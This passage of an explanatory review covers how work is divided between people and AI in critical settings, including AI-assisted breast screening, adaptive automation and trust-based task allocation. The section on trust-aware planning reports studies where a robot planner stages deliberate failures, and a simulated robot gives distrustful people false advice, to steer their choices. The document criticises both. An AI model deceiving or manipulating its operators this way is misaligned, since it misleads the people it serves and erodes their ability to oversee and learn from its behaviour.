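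The AI also helped radiologists read the scans. They could see each scan's score and, if it was 8 or more, display marks around suspicious areas after looking at the scan without them. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
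| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. The assignment rule reduced the readings, but it probably doesn't explain the extra cancers found, because removing the second reader from most scans gives people fewer chances to notice a cancer. The scores and marks are a more likely explanation. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly to make them more alert when reading high-risk scans. But no group in the trial had the assignment rule without the marks, so the trial cannot separate the two effects.

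The main worry about using fewer readers was that they would miss cancers that appeared later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, gives the final results for interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 82 cases against 93 according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20 per cent higher. The result supports this, because the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher.

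Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than from a drop in missed cancers, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. It is reassuring that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade. The next screening rounds should show how much the earlier detection helped.

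Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method. In November 2026 England launched a trial of AI in breast screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

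MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every scan. A hospital that applied the rule fully would leave the lowest-risk scans to the software alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that examined this using 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the scans the AI rated as high risk, their reading workload would have fallen by about 70 per cent, and the programme would have missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers it had found at screening.

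At the detection rate of MASAI's standard group, double reading finds about 500 cancers in 100,000 women. Missing 2.7 per cent of them would mean 13 or 14 missed cancers, while saving about 140,000 of 200,000 readings, or roughly 10,000 readings for each missed cancer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the radiologists do with the time saved. If they use it to examine high-risk women more thoroughly, the programme may find more additional cancers than it misses. If the hospital employs fewer radiologists instead, patients gain nothing in return for the missed cancers.

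AI alone also did well in a prospective trial, ScreenTrustCAD. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that the AI found 98 per cent as many cancers as standard reading, with a margin of error from 93 to 104 per cent. The reviewers advise against averaging this result with those of MASAI and a Korean trial, because the three trials were designed to answer different questions. MASAI tested a way of assigning and supporting readers, while ScreenTrustCAD tested whether AI could replace them.

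### Assigning a case to one party or combining both

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists should see an AI's prediction in every case, which would seem best if the AI and the radiologist have different information. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from the chest X-rays of 324 past patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

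The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to its own but did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

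Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds. In ideal reasoning, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what the radiologist did not already know. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight (*b* was less than *d*) and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

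Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The AI's prediction, which by itself would triple the odds, is based only on the same shadow, so the radiologist should stay at 67 per cent. Treating the prediction as independent evidence would give odds of 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. Giving it half weight would give about 78 per cent, which is still too high. A radiologist can therefore underrate the AI in general and still be misled by it. Agarwal and colleagues show that if radiologists' only error were giving the AI too little weight, its predictions would never make their decisions worse. The predictions can do harm when radiologists also count the same evidence twice.

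The researchers then used their data to calculate the best way to assign cases, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, it was best to use either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction. Few cases went to a radiologist with AI assistance, though many more would have if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. This fits the general finding that human-AI pairs tend to do worse than the better partner alone.

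The result is a calculation from experimental data, and nobody ran the assignment system in a hospital. Radiologists who knew that the AI had passed a case to them might read it differently, because they could infer that the AI's prediction was uncertain. The AI also dates from 2019, and its users had little time to learn how it behaved. In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists with AI support found more cancers. They worked with it for up to twenty months and learned the outcomes of the women they recalled. The AI also marked a place on the image, which a radiologist can check more easily than a probability. Hiding the AI's prediction from radiologists is therefore not always best, but a hospital should test that option before it assumes that more information will help.

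### Changing the division during the work

A scan can wait in a queue, and the job ends once somebody has read it. An aircraft in flight needs continuous control, so assigning that work moment by moment means handing over an unfinished task. The machine decides when to do this in *adaptive* allocation, and the operator decides in *adaptable* allocation. The British signallers described earlier have an adaptable system, because they can set a train's route themselves or leave it to the automation. The system would be adaptive if it took over route setting whenever it calculated that a signaller had too many late trains.

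Operators always know about a change they made themselves, and they may know things that no sensor records, such as that a colleague is about to go off shift. But deciding when to hand over is an extra task, and it comes when they are busiest. In John Lee and Neville Moray's pasteurisation plant, most operators who were struggling with manual control never switched to automatic control. Adaptive allocation can help such operators without a request, provided that the machine correctly detects when they need help.

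Designers can combine the two by having the machine ask for consent before it takes over (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or give the operator time to object (level 6). The second option suits an operator who is too overloaded to answer.

An adaptive system needs a trigger, a signal for when to change the division of work. Designers mainly use four kinds, and an estimate of the operator's trust can serve as another.

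| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | More than 15 aircraft in a controller's sector | The same load affects a novice and a veteran differently |
| Performance | The operator misses two alarms | The harm may already have happened |
| Physiology | Heart rate rises and breathing quickens | Fear, illness or a walk upstairs can have the same effect |
| Events | An engine fails | The designer has to foresee the event |

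*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which signals are useful. The study used the NASA Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation in which one person does four jobs at once: keeping a crosshair on a moving target, resetting gauges and lights that go out of range, pumping fuel between tanks and following radio instructions. Using recordings of nine people, the researchers trained controllers on different combinations of signals and estimated how well each would choose which job to automate.

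Information about the jobs, such as which gauge was out of range, was the most useful. Adding heart rate, breathing and similar signals improved the estimated result a little. A controller given only an estimate of the person's workload did slightly worse than one that acted at random. The estimated results were all within about 2.5 per cent of one another and come from very few people, so their exact order is uncertain. They are still evidence against using estimated workload as the only trigger, because detecting that someone is overloaded may not show which job the machine should take over.

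### What a handover costs

Whoever takes over a task has to notice the change, learn the current situation and take control. Bainbridge's operators made time for this by coming in before their shift, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has to do it immediately.

A temporary handover to the machine is worthwhile only if

g × t > h₁ + h₂

where *g* is the work it saves per minute, *t* is how long it lasts, and *h₁* and *h₂* are the costs of handing the task over and taking it back. Suppose software can take over routine radio calls from an air traffic controller, which saves 10 seconds of work a minute. Checking that the software has the right aircraft takes 15 seconds, and catching up afterwards takes 30. The handover pays off only if the rush lasts longer than four and a half minutes. In a three-minute rush, it costs the controller 15 seconds more than it saves.

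The first 15 seconds also fall at the start of the rush, when the controller can least spare them. A centre that knows from the timetable when traffic will build up can schedule the change a few minutes earlier, which it cannot do with a trigger that responds only after overload begins.

Frequent switching makes these problems worse. If the software takes over whenever a workload score rises above 70 and hands back control whenever it falls below 70, a controller whose score hovers around that figure may get the radio back every few seconds. Designers can prevent this by using two thresholds, such as taking over at 80 and handing back at 60, or by setting a minimum time between changes. The drawback is that help sometimes arrives late or continues longer than necessary.

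Some handovers save no work but are still worthwhile, such as short periods of manual control that maintain an operator's skills. The organisation should count them as training.

### Three strategies on the NASA battery

Singh and colleagues also tested adaptive allocation with 19 new participants. They compared three controllers, each of which could automate one of the four jobs at a time, and the automation did the job almost perfectly. The first controller followed fixed rules. When it estimated that the participant was overloaded, it automated the job farthest from the one the participant was working on. The second had learned from the earlier recordings when to automate each job. The third had the same training but kept learning during the session. Every participant had one session of about 52 minutes with the fixed rules and another with one of the two learning controllers. The workload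 varied between low, normal and excessive during the sessions.

| | Fixed rules | Trained beforehand | Still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Failures with gauges and lights | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Failures in managing fuel | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Failures with radio instructions | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Trust, rated during the session (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
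| Effort, rated during the session (1–5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| "I can rely on the AI", rated afterwards (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.0 |
| NASA-TLX workload, rated afterwards | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |

No controller was best at everything. The controller with fixed rules did best with fuel, which needs prolonged, steady attention. The one that had finished its training did best at tracking and monitoring, and the one that was still learning did best with the radio. To choose between the controllers, an organisation would have to decide how bad a failure in each job is.

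More automation did not always mean better results. The controller with the fewest monitoring failures automated monitoring least often, and the one with the fewest radio failures automated the radio least. Since the automation hardly ever failed, most of the failures must have happened while the participant was doing the job. Singh and colleagues suggest that the timing of automation matters as much as the amount, and that too much automation may leave people slow to respond when they take a job back. The experiment did not separately measure any such delay at handover.

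Participants' opinions of the controllers partly conflicted with their results and with each other. During the session, participants most trusted the controller that was trained beforehand. On the questionnaire afterwards, the controller that was still learning scored better on most of the trust questions, even though it had the most monitoring failures and the highest workload ratings. About half the participants used one learning controller and the rest used the other, so differences between the two groups may explain some of this. The researchers also made many comparisons in a small sample, and a few of the significant differences are probably due to chance. The lower workload with the controller trained beforehand is more convincing because it appears both during and after the session.

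The experiment cannot show whether adaptive allocation is worthwhile, because it had no condition in which people did everything by hand, kept a fixed division of work, or chose for themselves what to automate.

### Whether a changing division confuses operators

Critics of shifting tasks between operator and machine fear that operators will lose track of who is doing what. Both might then do the same task, such as adding fuel to a tank, or neither might do it because each leaves it to the other. The second error is more dangerous in a critical organisation because the display may not show that neither is doing the task.

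Answers from the NASA battery experiment give this fear some support. Participants agreed that it was difficult to tell what the AI would do next, with average ratings of 4.31 out of 5 for the fixed rules, 4.44 for the controller trained beforehand and 3.9 for the one still learning. The screen showed in green which job the machine was doing, so people could see the current division of work, but they still found the next change hard to predict. This was true even of the fixed rules, which depended on an estimate of the participant's workload. Participants could not see that estimate, so they could not easily guess when it would cross a threshold.

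Unpredictable assignments need not cause confusion about who has a job, however. Singh and colleagues did not count the occasions when both parties acted or neither did, and a fixed division would also have produced some failures. People also change roles safely in other settings. Two pilots can pass control of an aircraft back and forth during a flight because one announces the handover and the other confirms having control. Changes are dangerous mostly when they happen silently or too fast for anyone to confirm.

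Adaptable allocation avoids much of the problem because operators know what they have just changed, but they can forget a setting they chose an hour ago. In an adaptive system, designers can announce each change before it happens, give the reason and keep the old arrangement until the other party confirms. They can also have visible events, such as a gauge going out of range, trigger changes rather than a hidden workload score. Confirmation takes time, so responses needed within seconds should stay with the machine permanently.

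Assigning work by case carries less of this risk. In MASAI, each scan's score appeared in the work list, and a scan stayed with its reader until the reading was finished. An organisation that can divide its work into separate cases therefore has a reason to try that before changing the division from moment to moment. If it cannot, it should test a changing division against a fixed one, using the same operators, and count the jobs that nobody did.

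## Using trust to assign tasks

An autonomous system improves results only when operators use it, and their use depends partly on how much they trust it. An organisation can therefore get worse results from the most accurate system available than from a less accurate one that its operators are more willing to use. If so, organisations should consider operators' trust, along with accuracy and speed, when dividing tasks between operators and the system.

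### When the more accurate system gives worse results

Suppose a control room can install one of two diagnostic systems. System A is right in 95 per cent of cases, but operators use it in only 60 per cent and make their own diagnosis in the rest. System B is right in 92 per cent, and operators use it in 95 per cent. Operators working alone are right 85 per cent of the time. If *u* is the share of cases in which they use the system, *a* its accuracy and *h* their own, the control room's overall accuracy is

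P = u × a + (1 − u) × h

| | System's accuracy | Use | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 60% | 91.0% |
| System B | 92% | 95% | 91.65% |
| System A after training | 95% | 90% | 94.0% |

B is currently slightly better, with six or seven more correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases. But if training raises the use of A to 90 per cent of cases, A will give 30 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 than it does now. A is better than B once operators use it in more than 66.5 per cent of cases.

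Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, apply the same mixture to a series of decisions, where a person sometimes follows the software and sometimes falls back on their usual practice. They prove that even rare departures from the software's plan can produce far worse results than either the plan or the usual practice alone. For example, software might advise an operator to let a tank's water level fall, then start a second pump ten minutes later to refill it. An operator who lets the level fall but doesn't start the pump may do worse than one who ignores both steps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore calculate the advice that works best when people follow only part of it.

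Merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode 71 per cent of a tool's recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent. In Alibaba's warehouses, researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where workers would probably have rejected the original. Rejections fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. Some of the workers' rejections had been sensible, because the software did not account for certain items that could be folded or squeezed into a smaller box.

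The control-room example assumes that operators ignore A at random. If they could recognise its mistakes, all of A's errors might fall among the 40 per cent of cases they handle themselves. A would then be right every time they used it, and overall accuracy would be 60 + 0.4 × 85 = 94 per cent without any training. Training should not discourage operators from overriding A when they recognise a mistake.

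### Accuracy against agreement

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that an AI can lose influence by correcting people. In their model, people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident. An AI that contradicts people when they are confident therefore has less influence when they are unsure and need help.

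The test of this idea used pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. People working alone were right 65.1 per cent of the time.

| What the AI was designed to do | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Be as accurate as possible | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Produce the best team results | 65.0% | 70.9% |
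| Switch between agreeing and correcting | 82.6% | 75.1% |

In the second and third rows, the team does better with a less accurate AI, as in the example of systems A and B. But the gains are under two percentage points, and the experiment simulated people's reliance on the AI using the rule that Amin and colleagues had assumed. It therefore shows the consequences of that rule but doesn't test whether people follow it.

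The switching system did best, but it raises a problem for critical organisations. It combines one model that imitates people's judgement when they feel sure with another designed to be accurate when they feel unsure. In the researchers' model, confident people ignore the AI, so the imitation cannot improve any decision and serves only to earn trust. In a real control room, an operator who is confident but wrong might heed a warning, but this system would confirm their judgement instead.

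*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) makes a better case for giving up some accuracy, arguing that a slight loss may be worthwhile if it makes performance more predictable. Its calculation of a team's results includes the effort of checking the AI's advice. Operators who know where a system tends to fail can concentrate their checks there, whereas agreement doesn't help them decide when to check.

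### Changing the assignment or changing the trust

Before choosing between A and B, the control room's managers should find out why operators reject A. If operators underestimate A, supervised practice could lead them to use it more and improve results more than switching to B would. If they reject it because it takes too long to read, a better display may help more than training. If they have good reason to distrust it for one kind of fault, managers can assign those faults to the operators and leave the rest to A. B is the better choice when the operators' distrust is unlikely to change soon, or when managers need results before they can train anyone.

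High use of a system can mean that operators accept more of its errors. In 1,000 cases, B makes 80 errors and operators accept about 76 of them, while A makes 50 and they accept 30. Overall accuracy is still higher with B because operators diagnose fewer cases themselves and so make fewer mistakes of their own. But if B's errors are more dangerous, A may be preferable for the control room despite its lower overall accuracy.

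The figure for how much operators use the system should come from a trial in which the software records what they do. A trust questionnaire cannot replace the trial, because trust ratings often predict reliance only weakly.

### Who can do a task and who can help

The example sends each case to either the operator or the system. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method of the same name, in which designers also identify who can support whoever does the task. The method starts from capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do an activity competently alone. A person or machine that lacks part of this depends on others. The dependence is "hard" if the work cannot succeed without help and "soft" if help would merely improve it.

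Support can create new needs. A guide dog can help a blind person find the way, but the person must then direct the dog. Similarly, an operator who uses software to diagnose faults may have to tell it which sensors are out of service.

Coactive design gives an organisation another way to respond to distrust. An operator who would not let software open a relief valve alone might allow it if the display showed what the software was about to do and the operator could stop it. The software would keep the task, and the operator would support it. A designer who considered only whether a person or a machine should do the task might have moved all of it to the operator.

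### The ladder of trust

Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2023) combine coactive design with trust in what they call a ladder of trust. Members of a team, both people and robots, move up or down the ladder as their teammates gain new information about three qualities:

- capability: whether a member can perform a function at that moment, which includes being in the right place and not being busy
- predictability: how likely the member is to complete it
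- integrity: whether the member works within the team's goals and its moral, legal and ethical limits

The member best suited to a job may have a low trust rating from the others. Baber and colleagues suggest that it might then be better to give the job to the next most suitable member, as long as that member is also likely to stay within the limits. The assignment becomes a kind of contract between whoever does the job and those it affects.

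To score predictability, they turn the colour code of coactive design into numbers.

| Score | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Can do it without help | Can make it more efficient |
| 2 | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| 1 | Can do part of it and needs support | Must help for it to succeed |
| 0 | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A computer simulation of four agents in a maze illustrates the approach. One agent can collect the red squares as tokens, but the squares trap other agents until a teammate frees them. The team's goal is for everyone to leave by the shortest route, which can conflict with an agent's own goal, such as collecting tokens.

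The simulation shows that a computer can run such a scheme, but not that a team would benefit from it. No people took part, and the researchers assigned the scores from their own assumptions about each role. They report that a combined measure of trust rose and fell during the mission, but they give no figures for how well the team did and do not compare the method with one that ignores trust.

Adding the ratings together can also mislead. As performers, the token collector and a "neutral" agent both total 9 over four functions, but the collector scores 3 for gathering tokens and 1 for helping teammates, while the neutral agent scores 0 for gathering and 3 for helping. A leader who chose by total score could send either one to free a trapped colleague, although only the neutral agent can do it without help.

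### Artificial trust

Artificial trust is a machine's computed estimate of how far it can count on a teammate for a given task. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, use it to assign tasks between a person and a robot. They describe each task by the level of each ability it requires, from 0 to 1. For each teammate, the robot stores a lower and an upper limit for what that teammate's ability might be. If the requirement lies between the limits, trust for that ability is

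(upper limit − requirement) / (upper limit − lower limit)

For each ability, the robot's trust in a teammate is 1 if the task's requirement is at or below the lower limit of the robot's estimate, 0 if it is at or above the upper limit, and falls linearly in between. The robot multiplies these values to get its overall trust. Suppose carrying a casualty requires 0.6 for strength and 0.3 for navigation, and the robot estimates a firefighter's strength at between 0.4 and 0.8 and navigation at between 0.2 and 0.7. Trust is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The robot combines trust with the reward for success and the cost of using each teammate, assigns the task to whichever offers the higher expected total, and adjusts the limits after seeing the outcome.

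In simulations with a simulated human teammate, this method earned more than random assignment or an earlier method based on capability and speed. A real newcomer might fare badly, because the limits start at 0 and 1 for everyone. An expert and a novice would both start with a trust of 0.1 for a task that requires 0.9. If the robot then gave the hard tasks to someone else, the expert would have little chance to prove the estimate wrong.

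Ability is only part of what makes a teammate dependable. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) extends coactive design with a table in which the designer answers three yes-or-no questions about each task: can they do it, will they do it, and do outside factors such as rules allow it? The designer answers for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and a single "no" rules out that option.

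One example task is making fries. The machine is not allowed to hold a knife. The person does not know how to fry, is afraid of burns and refuses to peel potatoes alone.

| Step | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peeling | No: unwilling | Yes | Yes |
| Chopping | Yes | No: not allowed | No: not allowed |
| Frying | No: unable and unwilling | Yes | No: person unable and unwilling |

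Willingness here means willingness to take a particular role in a particular task. Someone may be happy to carry a light box alone and unwilling to carry it with a robot, but happy to have the robot's help with a heavy one. A single score for "willingness to work with robots" would not capture these differences.

The researchers first tried a longer table with two pairs of experts, who found it overwhelming. They then tested the shorter one in an online focus group of two firefighters and three researchers. The group had to plan a search for people in a burning building that firefighters could not enter, using a robot that could drive itself or be driven remotely by a firefighter. Four of the five said the table would help with planning, and one valued it for showing when an AI is able and willing to do a task but not allowed to.

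The group also struggled with basic definitions, such as whether a firefighter who steers the robot is doing the task, supporting the robot or sharing the work. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest splitting such a task further, for instance into deciding on the next movement and physically making it. Participants also wanted a way to choose among the options that the table left open, and one would not use the table when conditions change quickly. A few experts found the table useful for discussion, but nobody measured whether it leads to better assignments or faster rescues.

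Centeio Jorge's (2026) dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, reports a study in which people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences in routine work but put efficiency first when a task was urgent or the stakes were high. A hospital could therefore let nurses' preferences influence who restocks the drug cabinet but not who responds to a cardiac arrest. Centeio Jorge adds that recognising people's willingness to do a task may make teamwork more sustainable, which matters to critical organisations too, since most of their shifts contain no emergency.

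### Planning around a person's trust

A robot can also take people's trust in it into account when choosing its next action. Because the robot cannot observe that trust directly, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a hidden state. The planner keeps a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7. It updates these probabilities based on the robot's successes and failures and whether the person intervenes, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the whole task.

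In their experiment, a robot cleared a table, and the person could let it take each object or step in.

| | Water bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that ignored trust started with the glass, which was worth most, and people often stopped it. The trust-aware planner started with the bottles, which were safe to drop, and left the glass until last. Under this planner, the 201 people who watched videos online intervened 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. The 20 people who worked with a real robot never intervened for the can, and intervened 71 per cent less often for the glass. Team scores were significantly higher in both groups.

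The order of the objects might explain much of this gain. A robot that always began with the safest object could have done as well without estimating anyone's trust, but the experiment did not include such a robot. Modelling trust also helped predict people's choices only slightly better. This simple rule is already useful in a hospital, where nurses could watch a new pump handle harmless fluids before it handles dangerous drugs.

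The robot in these experiments never failed. Chen and colleagues then simulated one that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try would score 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person ought to step in. The planner had the robot reach for the can first, to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person did nothing, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would be worried enough to take the glass. This plan scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for one designed to maximise trust. This is good evidence that, at least within the model, maximising trust does not always give the best result.

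It also shows how a planner can manipulate people. The robot arm had to fail on purpose because it could not speak. A machine with a screen could display "I will probably drop the glass" and get the same result honestly. The model also assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Once operators found out that some failures were staged, that assumption would no longer hold, and they could no longer learn from any failure.

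Whether a planner manipulates people depends partly on its assumptions about them. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), one simulated robot assumed that people with low trust do the opposite of what it advises. It deliberately manipulated distrustful people by giving them bad advice to get the action it needed. Adding a reward for gaining trust could prevent this, but would also create an incentive to please people. A critical organisation would therefore do better to forbid false advice and staged failures. The planner could still choose the order of tasks, the timing of a handover and how much true information to display.

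### Enough trust for the job

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose "satisficing", which means aiming for sufficient trust rather than as much trust as possible. How much is sufficient depends on the situation. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little trust to work alone, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians needs a great deal.

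When trust does not match the situation, the team can raise it, for example by explaining a robot's mistake, or lower it by warning that a task may be too hard for the robot. The team can also reduce the amount of trust required by giving people more control. This third option is the most useful addition to the choice between A and B. Operators who will not let system A act on its diagnosis may still be willing to use it if they decide what happens next, because a mistake would then be easier to catch.

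Webb and Hunt propose that each robot estimate how far it can trust each teammate and how far each teammate trusts it. Signs of falling trust in the robot include fewer delegated tasks, more overrides and people keeping their distance. They also describe an experiment in which 22 participants each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. However, the researchers deliberately interrupted communication in one condition, which could have harmed both trust and coordination. Movement is therefore a possible warning sign, but it is too early to reassign work based on it. The wider proposal is still an outline and needs testing as a whole.

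### Prejudice and resentment

When tasks are assigned by trust, prejudice can affect who gets them. Operators may distrust system A because they dislike its manufacturer, or prefer system B because it has a pleasant voice. With the ladder of trust, a capable teammate could lose work because the others had the wrong impression, and then have no chance to correct it. System A could lose work this way if B were installed.

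This is a strong objection to judging the system by operators' distrust, but distrust still matters because it lowers the use of A just as much when it is unjustified. The control room can test for prejudice by showing operators diagnoses from both systems without saying which system produced each one. If operators then accept A's diagnoses as readily as B's, the label is causing the distrust. The control room can still choose B for now, but it should set a date to try A again and let operators see A's results in the meantime.

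People may also resent a machine that scores them. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, describe a loop in which the machine's estimate of a person changes the assignment, the assignment changes the person's trust, and that trust changes how the person works. An operator who learns that the software has stopped giving them difficult faults may cooperate less, which could lower their score again. Resentment of the software might also spread to the robot. *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction* notes that it is unclear whether people separate their trust in a robot from their trust in the software that assigns the work.

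Their complaint may be justified, because a person's trustworthiness has no true value to check the estimate against. The estimate is even less reliable when it is based on few attempts. An operator who fails once in three attempts has a success rate of 67 per cent, which may reflect a single bad day. Operators who get the hardest cases will also look worse unless the software describes the difficulty correctly. Centeio Jorge warns that machines that judge people could harm them and undermine their autonomy.

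Operators would have less reason for resentment if they could see the estimate, correct it and override the assignment based on it. The software could also ask them which tasks they feel able and willing to do, which Centeio Jorge suggests would give it better information. Operators will answer honestly only if admitting a weakness does not count against them, so the organisation should keep these answers out of decisions on pay and promotion.

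## Symbiosis: person and machine as partners who depend on each other

Researchers who write about symbiosis want the operator and the machine to depend on each other and to achieve together what neither could alone. This is a closer partnership than assigning tasks by ability or by trust, which still treats the two as separate workers. Licklider, an American psychologist, borrowed the word from biology in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). A fig tree cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree. Licklider hoped that people and computers would one day think together in a similarly close union.

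### Licklider's partnership

In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his own working hours. About 85 per cent of his supposed thinking time went on getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise, he spent several hours converting the results to a common measure and then a few seconds seeing the answer. The amount of clerical work also influenced which problems he tried to solve.

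If a computer did all this preparation instantly, people would have time for more than six times as much real thinking in the same working day (1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7). This figure is an upper limit based on one person's diary. It assumes that people learn nothing from the preparation, though someone who plots a graph by hand may notice an odd point that they would miss in a finished graph.

Licklider divided the work as follows.

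| People | Computers |
|---|---|
| Set the goals and the criteria for success | Turn hypotheses into models and test them against data |
| Ask questions and form hypotheses | Answer questions, calculate, simulate and plot |
| Judge the results and guide the work | Evaluate proposed actions when there is enough data for statistics |
| Handle very unlikely events | Help with diagnosis and recognising patterns, in a secondary role |

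The table looks much like the 1951 list of human and machine abilities. But Licklider expected human and machine contributions to blend so completely in many operations that nobody could separate them neatly. He also expected the computer to help while the person was still formulating the problem, whereas the computers of 1960 could only follow procedures worked out in advance.

Licklider excluded one common arrangement from symbiosis. In some large control systems, engineers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so operators did whatever the engineers could not automate. These operators were there "more to help than to be helped". Giving people the leftover tasks therefore does not create a partnership, even though the machine depends on them.

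Licklider also expected symbiosis to be a passing stage, because machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. That left about 5 years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

### Four dimensions of symbiosis

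Sixty years later, researchers were still working out what the word meant. Gerber, Derckx and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptualization of the Human-Machine Symbiosis*, reviewed the literature to establish the aims, requirements and boundaries of symbiosis, and described their account as the first of its kind. Inga, Ruess and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine Symbiosis*, still found no clear consensus. They proposed a definition for machines that are physically coupled to a person, such as an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a patient wears to walk. It has four dimensions:

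- Task: person and machine work on a common task, both in deciding what to do and in doing it.
- Interaction: each has a model of its own intentions and the other's. The two models can differ, but they must be compatible.
- Performance: together they do better than either could alone.
- Experience: the person accepts the machine, feels in control of what happens and may come to feel that the machine is part of their body. At best they experience flow, the absorption that comes when a task's difficulty matches one's skill.

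With the exoskeleton, the patient might decide where to step while the machine controls the leg's movement. If the machine detects an obstacle the patient has not seen, it might briefly lead in choosing the step too. Inga and colleagues want the stronger partner to lead at each level and the roles to switch smoothly. They call the relationship symmetric in the task, but the person must always be able to switch the machine off.

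Their definition of symbiosis includes better performance, so a partnership that performs badly does not count as symbiotic, and no experiment could show that symbiosis harms results. To test whether symbiosis works, a designer should first describe the arrangement, for example what each partner can see of the other's intentions, and measure performance separately.

### Supervisory control, shared control and teaming

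Several other arrangements also involve people and machines working closely together.

| Arrangement | How the work goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control | The person starts, monitors and adjusts a process that otherwise runs automatically | A signaller watches software set routes for trains |
| Shared control | Both act on the same controls at the same time | A driver and an assistance system both turn the steering wheel |
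| Teaming | Both work towards a common goal and coordinate their roles | A firefighter and a robot search different rooms |
| Symbiosis | Each also needs the other for the result | A patient and an exoskeleton walk together |

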